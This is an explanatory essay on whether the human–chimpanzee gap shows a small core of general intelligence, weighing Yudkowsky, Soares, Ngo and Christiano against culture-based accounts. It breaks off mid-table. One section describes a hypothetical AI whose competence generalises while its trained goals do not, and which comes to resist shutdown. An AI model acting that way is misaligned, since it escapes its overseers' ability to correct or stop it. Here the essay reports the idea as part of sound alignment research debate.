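# The Chimpanzee-to-Human Gap as Evidence for a Small Core of General Intelligence

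## The argument from chimpanzees to a core of intelligence

Humans and chimpanzees share an ape ancestor that lived roughly six million years ago. Their bodies and brains remain alike in many ways, yet only humans write, do algebra or fly to the Moon. Biologists and psychologists have long tried to explain this difference, which also interests researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Two of these researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), infer from the gap that somewhere on the human line evolution produced a *core of general intelligence*, a compact mechanism, simple to specify, that lets a mind solve problems in many domains that played no part in shaping it. Other researchers attribute the gap to culture and language, to sheer brain size, or to a change in what natural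 selection favoured.

### The facts on which all sides agree

The date of the split comes mainly from DNA. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) compared the stretches of DNA that line up reliably across species and estimated that the human and chimpanzee lines split 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. Using the same method, they estimated that the gorilla line had branched off by about 10.6 million years ago and the orangutan line by about 18 million. Some anatomists use an older date for the human–chimpanzee split, around eight million years ago. Either date is recent by the standards of mammal evolution, which is precise enough for the argument.

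Brain volume is easy to compare across living and fossil species because it can be estimated from the inside of a skull. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives an average of 405 millilitres for chimpanzees and 1,330 for living people, a ratio of about 3.3. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers*, a study of a fossil child's skull from southern Africa, gives a range of 307 to 461 millilitres for individual chimpanzees, well below the human range. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives the usual summary that human brains are three to four times the size of those of great apes.

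The fossils from the human side of the split fill in some of the path between the two figures:

| Species | Mean volume (ml) | Range (ml) |
|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, about 7 million years ago | 360–370 | one skull |
| *Australopithecus afarensis*, 3.9–3.0 million years ago | 446 | 387–550 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 959 | 780–1,225 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 |
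| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 |

These rows are not a sequence of ancestors, and Tattersall and colleagues object strongly to treating the fossil record as one steadily improving lineage. Brains grew in bursts, and separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*. In our own species they have since shrunk, to an average about 11 per cent below that of the Ice Age. Overall, though, brains on the human side stayed about as big as a chimpanzee's for the first few million years after the split, and nearly all the growth came later.

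Humans and chimpanzees differ far more in what they have done with their brains than in the brains themselves. *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* (Wilson, 2021) reports that chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, make and use tools, hunt in groups, share meat and carry out lethal attacks on their neighbours. *Unraveling the evolution of uniquely human cognition* (MacLean, 2016) lists human achievements that include calculus, satellite navigation, the search for life on other planets, and digital archives that explain how to do all of these things.

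### Cousins, not ancestors

Humans and chimpanzees both descend from an extinct ape, their last common ancestor, and both lines have been evolving for the same length of time since they split. Bonobos, which split from chimpanzees about two million years ago, are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are but behave quite differently from chimpanzees. They rarely use tools and hunt less, and no observer has confirmed that one bonobo killed another.

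So how closely the ancestor resembled a chimpanzee is an open question. Diogo, Molnar and Wood (2017), in *Bonobo anatomy reveals stasis and mosaicism in chimpanzee evolution*, compared more than 120 muscles of the head, neck and forelimbs and found no changes in bonobos since they split from chimpanzees, which makes the bonobo the better model of the ancestor for those muscles. MacLean cites work on skull growth suggesting that bonobos were instead the species that changed. Wilson also reports a reconstruction in which the ancestor lived in gorilla-like groups of one male and several females, and much of what chimpanzees and humans have in common evolved separately in each lineage.

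Researchers still use the comparison because they have little other evidence. African ape fossils from the right period are scarce, and fossils preserve little behaviour. Wilson defends the comparison by arguing that the ancestor, whatever its social life, was more like a chimpanzee than a human, and surely had no language, did not cook and did not habitually walk upright. That is nearly enough for the argument about intelligence, which requires an ancestor with an ape-sized brain and no mathematics. The early skulls in the table support the claim about brain size.

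The substitution introduces two errors, both of which make the case for a core look weaker than it is. A count of the differences between living humans and living chimpanzees includes changes on both branches, so it overstates how much changed on the human branch. And if chimpanzees have become cleverer since the split, the human gain is larger than the comparison suggests. Tattersall and colleagues suspect something like this, because they judge that the earliest members of the human line compared slightly unfavourably with today's great apes.

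### What "general" means here

Yudkowsky starts with the term *optimiser*, which means a process that searches for actions or designs that score well by some standard. Natural selection is an optimiser whose standard is reproduction. A planning mind is also an optimiser, as was Deep Blue, the chess computer that steered its games against Garry Kasparov towards positions it rated as wins.

*Generality* is the range of different problems a mind can learn to solve, as distinct from its skill at any one of them. Deep Blue lacked generality because it could only play chess. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example that bees make hives and beavers make dams, but a human engineer can study both and then design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection is also general, since it has produced eyes, wings and immune systems, but it is extremely slow. Yudkowsky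 therefore includes efficiency in his definition of intelligence, which is "efficient cross-domain optimization".

Generality comes in degrees. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses the objection that nobody can rank a good composer against a good novelist. It replies that this objection is weak when one party is better at a single thing and the other is better at two thousand. Humans and chimpanzees are clearly closer to that case.

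*Cumulative culture*, a term used mostly by critics of the argument, is knowledge and technique that build up over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. Calculus and a good bow are both examples.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky and the writers around him rarely lay the argument out in order. Pieced together from several of their texts, it runs as follows.

1. The biological change between the last common ancestor and modern humans was small, and it happened quickly.
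2. The gain in ability was very large.
3. The gain extends to tasks that natural selection never favoured, such as astrophysics.
4. So what evolution added was general, and not a bundle of special-purpose skills.
5. So what evolution added was compact.

The first premise depends on what one counts as small. A threefold increase in brain volume is modest beside the difference in achievement, and the DNA differences look tiny or considerable depending on how they are counted. Yudkowsky thinks that size explains little and that most of the difference is "almost certainly algorithmic", a matter of how the brain processes information. He argues that selection can enlarge an organ quickly, so if a scaled-up ape brain were enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner. This argument is in some tension with the premise it is meant to support, because if better algorithms took millions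 of years to evolve, perhaps the change was not so small. He answers that natural selection searches very poorly, by random mutation and without foresight, so even a modest discovery would take it a long time.

The second premise is ambiguous about whether individual humans or humanity as a whole became more capable. No single human ever invented calculus from nothing or built a Moon rocket. MacLean quotes the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy, who suggest that a child who grew up alone on a desert island might, as an adult, have cognitive skills only a little different from those of other great apes. Yudkowsky acknowledges that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better, and that crediting more of the Moon landing to population and writing leaves less to credit to the individual brain. In response, he imagines a brain–computer link that copies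 skills directly from one chimpanzee to the next. He thinks the chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. Nobody has run either experiment, and each persuades mainly people who already lean toward its conclusion.

Hardly anyone disputes the third premise. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay from April 2023, builds it into the definition of general intelligence, which is "whatever it is that lets human brains do astrophysics, category theory, etc." even though evolution did not select for either. (Category theory is a very abstract branch of mathematics.) The essay stresses that the sciences arrived together. Evolution was solving other problems, and its solution also worked for physics, chemistry and mathematics. The closest thing to direct preparation the essay acknowledges is a few simple traits, such as the ability to tell four objects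 from five at a glance.

The fourth step follows fairly naturally. Astronomy didn't help our ancestors have more children, so no part of the brain evolved specifically for it, and the abilities we use for it must have evolved for something else. But it is easy to overstate how general human intelligence is. Some people never learn linear algebra, and Yudkowsky prefers to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, rather than that humans have general intelligence.

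The last step, from a general core to a small one, is the hardest to justify, because a thing can be general without being compact. An encyclopaedia covers nearly every subject and is not short. To show that the core is small, proponents have to return to the first premise and argue that a small, quick change left little room for elaborate new machinery. But the addition may be small only because the ape brain beneath it was already elaborate, in which case the intelligence as a whole is not compact. Yudkowsky also has an argument for a compact core that does not rest on chimpanzees. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, asserts that "a relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated thinking machines work at all. The reasoning is that the world is orderly, so the methods for understanding and changing it are much the same everywhere,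 and any search that rewards success will tend to find them. On this view, the human case illustrates a more general principle.

### Three conclusions that often travel together

Writers use the chimpanzee comparison to support at least three claims. One, just described, is that a compact core of general intelligence exists.

Another argument is about the pace of AI. As AI researcher Richard Ngo states it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, humans became much more capable within a few million years of leaving the chimpanzee line, which was very fast by earlier standards, so AI systems may at some point start improving very fast too. This wouldn't require a core. If our ancestors' advantage came from crossing a threshold in communication, for example, AI systems might cross a threshold of their own and improve quickly without one. A compact core could also exist without causing sudden progress,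 if engineers approached it in slow, visible stages.

The remaining claim is that an intelligence can exceed the limits of its training and depart from the goals it was trained for. Natural selection "trained" human ancestors on a single standard, the number of surviving descendants. Brains adapted to making bows and arrows now program computers, and contraception shows that human goals did not stay tied to that standard. MIRI adds that the link between human behaviour and reproduction broke late and quickly, with modern technology. It had survived farming, which came some 40,000 years into what Yudkowsky treats as a 50,000-year ascent. Yudkowsky uses the idea of a core to explain why goals drift while ability grows. Reality corrects a mind that predicts badly, whatever its goals, but nothing comparable corrects a mind that still predicts well after its goals have drifted from its training.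 Ability would therefore carry over to new situations more reliably than the intended goals.

That explanation makes the case for separation depend partly on the existence of a core, though a weaker kind of separation needs no core. A moth, which nobody considers generally intelligent, stops serving its reproductive interests when it circles a lamp. Humans differ in that their competence survived the change of circumstances, although the original goal did not. The following chapters cover the core and this separation, and discuss the pace of AI only where a writer's argument about either depends on it.

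### Who accepts which step

Yudkowsky and Soares accept all five steps, and they see the core's small size as a reason to expect that AI training can reach it too.

Those who explain humanity's gain mainly by culture agree that it was enormous, but they reject the inference that it came from a general mechanism in the individual brain. In their account, evolution gave humans the skills and motives to learn from one another, and cumulative culture produced most of the remaining gain. MacLean, whose view is close to theirs, thinks the difference depends on an ability to understand other minds combined with a wish to cooperate, and doubts that a change to any one cognitive system could explain it.

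Those who emphasise brain size describe the human brain as a larger primate brain, with more neurons and no fundamentally new part. They can accept that it is general, and even that something compact makes it general, but they deny that this first appeared on the human line, because they think the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees already had a smaller amount of it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the change from chimpanzees to humans was quick and the gain large, but he rejects the idea that this speed implies a special mechanism. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes him arguing that chimpanzee evolution was not primarily selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, so simple changes that would have greatly improved all three could go unused until selection began to favour them. He is arguing against the forecast of sudden progress in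 AI, which does not require him to deny that the changes were simple, and he says himself that simple changes should not surprise us.

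## The case for a small core

Yudkowsky developed this view largely by arguing with people who expected AI to advance gradually. One of the first was the economist Robin Hanson, who debated him in 2008. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson thought an AI revolution would resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries.

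In the first of a series of written dialogues with Ngo in 2021, Yudkowsky recalled another part of the disagreement. Hanson had expected AI systems to need separate training in each domain, with little carrying over between domains. Yudkowsky had answered that humans design cars even though they have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex (which helps to control movement) but no "Car Design Cortex". By 2021 he thought events had supported a stronger version of his view than he had dared to argue, because the language model GPT-3 had a simpler design than he had thought necessary and generalised more widely.

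The brain has no region dedicated to designing cars, which suggests that humans design them with machinery that also does other things. This doesn't show how much machinery is involved. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky tried to learn more from the brain's evolutionary history.

### What brain growth implies

Yudkowsky began from his claim that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is algorithmic. Brains also grew, and he used that growth to infer what the better algorithms must have done.

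An animal can use ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, for its brain, its immune system or anything else, and natural selection favours each use only to the extent that it increases the number of surviving descendants. If a little more energy would do more good in the immune system than in the brain, selection favours animals that move some of it there. The shift continues until an extra unit of energy would bring the same benefit wherever it went.

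The human brain uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 per cent. Whether the saved energy goes to more neurons depends on how much they would help reproduction. If they would help little, the brain shrinks and the energy goes elsewhere, just as people whose rooms are already bright enough spend less on lighting when bulbs become more efficient. Yudkowsky gives two reasons why the benefit could be small. Extra thinking might lead to few extra descendants, because an animal that already outwits deer gains nothing by outwitting them more thoroughly. Alternatively, one part of the brain might scale badly and limit the rest, so that adding neurons produces little extra thinking.

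Brains more than tripled in size on the human line. Yudkowsky concludes that better algorithms raised the value of additional brain tissue, so that extra neurons produced significantly more thinking, which led to significantly more descendants. Economists call the equivalent effect in markets the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

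Bigger brains could in turn make better algorithms more valuable. An algorithmic improvement in a spider-sized brain runs on few neurons, so it brings little advantage and selection may never favor it. The same improvement in a large brain could bring a large advantage. Yudkowsky thinks such a feedback loop may have driven some of the growth, though he sees no way to measure it.

He is careful about how much he infers from the brain's final size. Human heads already make childbirth difficult, which might explain why brains stopped growing even if larger ones would have been useful. But some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived, and Neanderthals had slightly larger brains on average than people today. So he infers that selection has not pushed hard for larger brains very recently. He also allows that the value of extra thinking may have levelled off, in which case more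 efficient algorithms would now make brains smaller. Brains have shrunk by about 11 per cent since the Ice Age, which would fit that suggestion but doesn't show that algorithms were still improving.

Differences among living people provide little further evidence. Brain size and measured IQ correlate at around 0.3, and childhood nutrition or disease could account for some of that correlation. The mathematician John von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person, but his brain was not twice the size. This suggests to Yudkowsky that factors other than size can make a large difference.

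The weak point in the energy argument is that it assumes the algorithms improved. Brains will also grow if their algorithms stay the same but their surroundings start to reward thinking more, for example because there is more worth learning from other people. And if the algorithms did improve, we cannot tell from the growth whether the improvement was one compact mechanism or a hundred unrelated ones, since either could make extra neurons worth the energy they use. Yudkowsky himself says the record shows very little about quantities. He uses it mainly against the idea that each gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, since five million years of improvement needed only a few times as much brain.

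### Why no other species caught up

Yudkowsky then argues that if each step up in intelligence had been much harder for evolution than the one before, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have closed the gap. For example, if full grammar had taken far more evolution than protolanguage (strings of words without grammar), chimpanzees should have begun using protolanguage while our ancestors were slowly developing grammar, but they didn't. Poison, by contrast, has evolved in many species, and none has poisons so superior that it has taken over from the rest.

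Chimpanzees also could not copy humans' genetic improvements. A poorer country can grow quickly by importing knowledge from a richer one, but human genes did not spread to chimpanzees. Each lineage had to evolve its own improvements, so the gap between them could keep growing.

This inference assumes that evolution was selecting for the same abilities in chimpanzees as in humans. Even an easy improvement won't spread in a species that gains nothing from it, and Yudkowsky concedes that evolution need not produce the same outcome twice, even in similar animals. Christiano's answer to the whole argument starts from this point. Brains also grew separately in several lineages of *Homo*, which suggests more competition than the comparison with chimpanzees does. Our species may stand alone today because its nearest rivals died out, rather than because no other species came close to it in intelligence.

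Yudkowsky also raises the objection that selection for intelligence may have become far stronger on the human line, and he thinks it almost certainly did. A better brain is more likely to decide a contest between two humans than one between two scorpions, which armour may decide. If so, our ancestors' rapid progress might reflect a great deal of selection, with each unit of selection producing no more improvement than before.

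He replies, using standard results from population genetics, that the returns still cannot have fallen very far. A mutation whose carriers have fitness 1 + *s*, where the population average is 1, has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population. Spreading takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. Among half a million individuals, a mutation with an advantage of 3 per cent has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations to do so. With an advantage of 0.3 per cent, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If the advantage from improvements to the brain had kept shrinking at that rate, the brain would have nearly stopped improving.

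That rules out the combination of humans being only slightly cleverer than chimpanzees, selection being intense, and each mutation bringing a sharply smaller reproductive benefit than the last. But as Yudkowsky acknowledges, a mutation's reproductive benefit may not match the ability it adds. If everybody competes to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny difference in ability can produce a large difference in the number of children, and selection will keep favouring improvements that do little besides attract mates.

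Despite strong selection on the brain, a human brain still looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain. Yudkowsky's explanation is that complicated machinery has to evolve in order. If mutation B helps only animals that already carry mutation A, A must become common before selection can favour B, and both must become common before selection can favour a mutation C that needs them. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from the common ancestor. If each step takes 875 generations, that is enough time for a few hundred steps in strict sequence, although many independent improvements could spread at the same time.

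He therefore describes human intelligence as "icing" on a cake that chimpanzees share. By the same reasoning, if a research programme took eighty years to build an AI that really worked like *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see it take another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because most of the machinery would already be there.

The step from *Australopithecus* to modern humans is unlikely to have been a fluke, because it took so little time. The mere fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is weak evidence that it was easy, since intelligent observers will always find that it evolved on their planet, however improbable it was. The timing is more informative, according to an analysis by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that Yudkowsky illustrates with lockpickers. Many people try to open five locks in five hours, and each lock normally takes longer than that. The few who open all five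 will tend to find the openings spread across the whole five hours, whichever locks were hardest. Similarly, if the history of life contained several wildly improbable steps, the observers who eventually evolved should find those steps spread across billions of years.

Together, these arguments make a decent case that the last stretch of evolution toward human intelligence was short and not much harder than what came before. They are weaker evidence about what that evolution produced. A few hundred evolutionary steps could have assembled one new way of thinking, or made a few hundred small adjustments to attention, memory, vocal control and temperament.

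### Abilities that selection never favoured

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution found something general because people now use it for tasks they were never selected to do. In the 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection did not train humans to breathe underwater or fly into space, and that there is little outward sign that it trained them on a wider range of problems than chimpanzees. In his account, the genes that helped our ancestors chip flint handaxes and scheme against rivals were also enough for nuclear power. Soares makes the same point about the Moon landing in a 2022 essay on why capabilities generalise further than alignment, noting that humans did not first need generations of selection for rocket engineering.

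Such cases are stronger evidence than ordinary feats of animal skill. An ability that selection has favoured for millions of years, such as a spider's web-building, may rest on elaborate machinery built for that purpose alone, but nuclear engineering cannot. One ability acquired as a by-product might be an accident, but humans have dozens of them, in subjects with little in common, and it is hard to believe in a separate accident for each. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book makes a similar argument from the number of such abilities.

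Yudkowsky adds that animals have failed to evolve many things that would have helped them. Humans learned to work metal without a special-purpose instinct for it, but no other animal digs up iron ore, burns wood into charcoal and makes itself metal claws. If evolution could easily have found such an instinct, some species might have it by now.

Ngo objected that ignorance can also make abilities look more unified than they are, because we tend to lump human abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who had never heard of eyes and ears and would be too quick to assume that any creature able to see can also hear. He thought the opposite mistake was more serious here, because people who don't know what theorem-proving and toolmaking have in common will imagine that a mind could easily have one without the other.

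Either mistake is possible. We can't tell which one we are making from abilities that evolution didn't select for, such as physics and engineering, because they could rely on one mechanism that evolved for other purposes or on ten.

Ngo suggested that human intelligence is general partly because a genome is too small to record what an animal's parents knew about the world. Each individual has to learn it again, which favors learning that works for many subjects. This explanation doesn't depend on a special discovery, and Yudkowsky accepted it. But chimpanzees have the same limit in every generation, so it cannot explain the gap between the species by itself.

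### What the core is supposed to contain

Yudkowsky has described the core several times, always in very abstract terms. His central idea is the kind of search that makes a mind an optimiser. He calls it *consequentialism*, by which he means choosing actions based on what they would lead to, not the moral theory of that name.

A cat hunting a mouse does this to some degree. If the mouse starts in a different corner, the cat will move differently but still catch it. In Yudkowsky's account, though, the cat's ability is spread across many separate pieces, which evolution and the cat's own past failures have adjusted until they work together. Humans have pieces like these too, but they also search deliberately through imagined plans. He thinks that is part of the reason humans have spaceships and cats don't.

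The claim that one core serves so many purposes rests on how hard problems divide into subproblems. To prove a theorem, a mathematician looks for smaller theorems that would help, just as somebody planning a journey looks for places to change trains. Yudkowsky expects most processes that search for capable minds to find a set of overlapping patterns that work on all such subproblems before they find a separate trick for each one. His usual illustration is a system that learns to drive red cars. Someone could in principle build one that couldn't drive blue cars, but training a good driver wouldn't produce that limitation by default.

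The proposed core is small in the sense that the idea explaining why a large thing works can be much smaller than the thing itself. Yudkowsky made this argument in his second dialogue with Ngo, who had suggested that human goal-seeking carries over to modern life only because people can reflect on it or because modern life resembles the past. Yudkowsky disagreed, writing that "the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple." A steam engine, for example, has many parts, but a few laws of thermodynamics govern what it can do. He also offered the Apollo programme as deeper evidence for the theory of rational choice than anything economists had successfully predicted.

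So a core in this sense is a short principle that a large and messy brain follows imperfectly. It need not be a small piece of brain or a small number of genes, which makes the view easier to defend against anatomical objections, since failing to find a new organ in the human brain would not count against it. The definition also loosens the connection with chimpanzees. If even a cat has fragments of the core, then chimpanzees presumably have larger ones, and the principle did not first appear in the human lineage. Proponents still need to explain why humans follow it so much more closely.

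In the dialogues, Yudkowsky comes closest to an answer with a short evolutionary sketch. Our ancestors first became more intelligent, perhaps because mates preferred skilled handaxe makers, until their main challenge was other clever members of their own species. Selection then strongly favoured outwitting each other, which required good models of other minds. An animal that can model other minds can use the same ability to model its own. Once our ancestors could think about their own thinking, their intelligence became much more general, though they still lived on the same savannah under the same pressure to reproduce.

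He presented the sketch as a possible story and did not argue for it in detail. It is interesting mainly because it attributes so much to social life and to a change in what selection rewarded, the explanations his critics prefer. He and his critics still disagree about whether these changes produced a new level of general reasoning in each individual.

### Why goals are supposed to be different

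*AGI Ruin* claims that intelligence has a simple core, but that nothing equally simple aligns minds with what their makers want. Soares's essay explains the difference using the mathematical idea of an attractor, a state that a system moves towards from many different starting points, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever one lets it go. Soares thinks good reasoning is an attractor because very different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, in the way that counting apples and counting coins both teach arithmetic.

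But a mind at the bottom of the bowl could have almost any goal. Soares calls the goal a free parameter, meaning that the rest of the theory doesn't determine it. A mind that wants to cure disease and one that wants to fill warehouses with paperclips both need correct physics and workable plans, and they can get them without sharing a goal.

Soares imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems follow instructions, let designated characters switch them off, and answer moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes able to reason well far outside its training, which Soares calls the "sharp left turn". Its competence carries over to the new situations, but its good behaviour doesn't. The system need not rewrite its own code first. Soares notes that humans outstripped the other animals without rewriting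 their brains.

He also thinks that as a system becomes more capable, the behaviour its makers instilled becomes harder to maintain. A system that plans well will notice that, whatever its goal, it cannot achieve much after someone switches it off. If it accepts being switched off only out of habit from training, that habit conflicts with nearly every plan it makes. *AGI Ruin* compares this to teaching a machine arithmetic with one deliberate error, that 222 plus 222 is 555. The machine might repeat the error on the training problems, but the error contradicts everything else it knows.

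Like Yudkowsky, Soares cites the divergence of human goals from reproduction as evidence. He adds that clever modern people are often eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but show no such eagerness to stop enjoying food for its own sake and eat only as reproduction requires.

Ngo had raised a good objection to this example in 2021. Evolution could not have pointed our ancestors directly at genetic fitness, because they had no such concept, whereas an AI might understand obedience while its training was still shaping its goals. Yudkowsky answered that optimising hard for one thing tends to instil other things that accompanied it in the training environment. Soares adds in his essay that humans eventually learned the concept of genetic fitness and still did not adopt it as a goal.

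That shows that goals formed without a concept don't automatically change when the concept arrives. It is weaker evidence about a mind that has the concept from early on, because no such animal ever went through natural selection. The general argument about the free parameter doesn't depend on the human example, and it seems sound, since accurate beliefs leave many goals open. But it doesn't settle whether training can fix the goal firmly enough by other means. Soares thinks that is possible in principle, but complains that almost nobody is working on how to do it.

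### The account Yudkowsky has not published

In a written statement of his views from September 2021, Ngo argued that a major change in the brain's algorithms was unlikely, given how similar human and chimpanzee brains are and how little time evolution had. He therefore preferred an explanation that didn't require such a change, and he thought a good one existed. He added that Yudkowsky had no compelling account of the key cognitive differences between humans and chimpanzees, and that the closest thing he had seen was some brainstorming at the end of an old post.

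Yudkowsky replied that he has a more detailed picture but will not publish it. He thought a correct list of what GPT-like systems lacked would help people build dangerous AI, and he did not want to win the debate with an incorrect one. In a later dialogue with Ngo, he said that if a theory about the capabilities of advanced AI is true, "it is a disservice to Earth to speak it", and if it is false, nobody should rest an argument on it.

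He also gave a reason for saying so little that was unrelated to danger. He had found that people did not absorb the underlying idea from explanations. He thought they might need to work through many examples before they could recognise the same structure in different places, as a child may need to count both apples and money before seeing that the order of addition never matters. He had not worked out which exercises to give them.

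His silence is not evidence that he is wrong, since a chemist who refuses to publish the recipe for a nerve agent may still know it. The comparison is imperfect because the chemist's audience has usually seen other nerve agents, while nobody has seen another worked-out theory of the core. Yudkowsky also said that nobody else with a good understanding would publicly describe these things correctly. If so, we should expect there to be no convincing published theory, and its absence is not evidence for or against him. Outsiders have to judge the case on its public arguments, which concern brain growth, catching up and unselected abilities.

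Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who learned specific facts about how general intelligence works would find rough comparisons between AI and biology less convincing. He hoped this would persuade Ngo to change his mind in advance, without being told the details. Ngo answered that he had experienced the reverse. He had found the argument from human evolution fairly compelling until he looked into the specifics, and then came to think that a sharp cultural shift explained part of the jump from chimpanzees to humans.

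Ngo and Yudkowsky also looked for a prediction on which they disagreed. Ngo asked whether AI without much general intelligence could become better at science than a person of low intelligence, who would still have the core. Yudkowsky guessed that it could not, which Ngo called a strong prediction. The prediction is hard to check because, if an AI system does good science, one can say either that the prediction failed or that the system has acquired the core. Telling these apart would require a description of the core. Ngo proposed giving people an economics textbook for a month and then testing them against GPT-3, but Yudkowsky thought the comparison unfair because the people and GPT-3 would have learned from different material. Well-reviewed scientific papers by an AI would not have settled the matter either, since Yudkowsky thinks many papers by humans contain no real science.

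Soares responds to the charge that his view is unfalsifiable. He says in advance that he will not treat a language model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence that alignment is easy, so that nobody can later accuse him of ignoring a surprise. He admits that most of the early warning he expects is evidence we already have, so people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late, which he calls inconvenient. A technical understanding of intelligence that contradicts his picture could change his mind. He could also change his mind if AI systems pass certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he cannot say beforehand which levels and only hopes to recognise them when he sees them.

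## The case for culture and language

Yudkowsky attributes human power mainly to the individual brain. Many anthropologists, psychologists and biologists think instead that humans can do what chimpanzees can't mainly because they learn from one another and inherit knowledge built up over many generations. The best known are the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and the biologist Kevin Laland, who disagree about details, including how the process began.

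### Strain's expedition

*How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes a party of 27 Americans under Lieutenant Isaac Strain who set out in 1854 across the Isthmus of Darién, in what is now Panama, to look for a canal route. They were experienced frontiersmen with ample supplies, but they ignored the advice of the local Cuna and soon couldn't find food. They stopped catching fish when their fishhook broke, and they failed to make the kinds of spears, hooks and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. They poisoned themselves with plants and animals, including a deadly toad. Most survived on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Separated groups tried to signal each other with gunshots, but high-pitched sounds carry badly through forest, which is why the Cuna used drums. Six men died before a British survey team, with Cuna guides and canoes, rescued the rest.

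Strain's men had large brains, a language and strong reasons to cooperate. Human ancestors had foraged for about two million years, so Henrich argues that if evolution has prepared people for anything, it should be finding food in a warm climate. Yet the men starved in a forest where the Cuna had long prospered and monkeys also did well. They didn't know which plants were safe or how to make the tools they needed, and they couldn't work it out in time. Henrich thinks no individual Cuna had worked it out either, and that they had inherited the knowledge from earlier generations.

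The story of Strain's expedition is good evidence that cleverness is a poor substitute for local knowledge when people are trying to survive in unfamiliar country. It is weaker evidence about where that knowledge came from, since the Cuna had the same kind of brain as Strain. A Cuna teacher could probably have taught the party to build canoes, but could not have taught chimpanzees to do it. Henrich would agree, because he thinks humans evolved to learn from others. He and Yudkowsky disagree about what that ability consists of.

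### The ratchet

Tomasello calls the build-up of such knowledge the *ratchet effect*, after the toothed wheel whose catch stops it from slipping back. Scientific American's *What Makes Humans Different Than Any Other Species* describes one observation behind the idea. When a chimpanzee gets ants out of a nest with a stick, others may start using sticks too, but they pay little attention to its technique and don't try to improve on it. People copy the technique, and if somebody finds a better one, the next learners start from that one.

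*Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* notes that useless and harmful changes also build up in human cultures, and uses the term "ratchet effect" only for beneficial changes.

People can keep a good change without understanding it. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to maize meal. The alkali in the ash releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents pellagra, but according to Henrich the cooks told interviewers that adding ash was just their custom. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews laboratory studies in which volunteers form a chain, and each modifies an object, such as a paper aeroplane or a basket, and passes it to the next. The results can improve even when nobody knows why the changes work, provided that people copy the successful versions.

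Some inventions that look like feats of general reasoning may have come from copying whatever worked, much as natural selection produced eyes. This possibility weakens Yudkowsky's argument from abilities that selection never favoured. It is a less plausible explanation for the Moon landing, whose engineers calculated in advance what would work. Henrich points out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped people discover it. But engineers then used thermodynamics to build better engines, which blind copying doesn't explain.

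Tomasello traces the human talent for learning from others to *shared intentionality*, the ability to form a joint goal with someone and keep track of each other's part in it. In one Leipzig experiment, two partners had to pull a rope at the same time to bring a board with treats on it within reach. Three-year-olds cooperated wherever the treats lay on the board, and divided them equally. When chimpanzees did the task with the food in the middle of the board, the dominant one took it all, and after a few trials the other stopped pulling.

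The primatologist Christophe Boesch disputes this account. He reports that wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast take different roles in a hunt, some driving the monkeys and others blocking their path, which looks like a shared goal. Daniel Povinelli, by contrast, thinks Tomasello credits chimpanzees with too much understanding of other minds. The ratchet requires accurate copying, whatever makes it accurate, so it doesn't depend on who is right.

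### How accurate copying has to be

Transmission fidelity, the probability that a learner copies a skill correctly, has a surprisingly large effect on how long the skill lasts. Suppose that a skill passes down a single line, with each holder teaching one learner, who succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that the skill survives *t* handovers is *p* multiplied by itself *t* times, or *p*^*t*. Adding these chances together gives the average number of successful handovers before the skill dies out:

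*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p*/(1 − *p*)

The last column of the table assumes that one successful learner in ten also improves the skill.

| Fidelity | Average successful handovers | Average improvements before the skill dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 4 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 95% | 19 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 99 | 9.9 |

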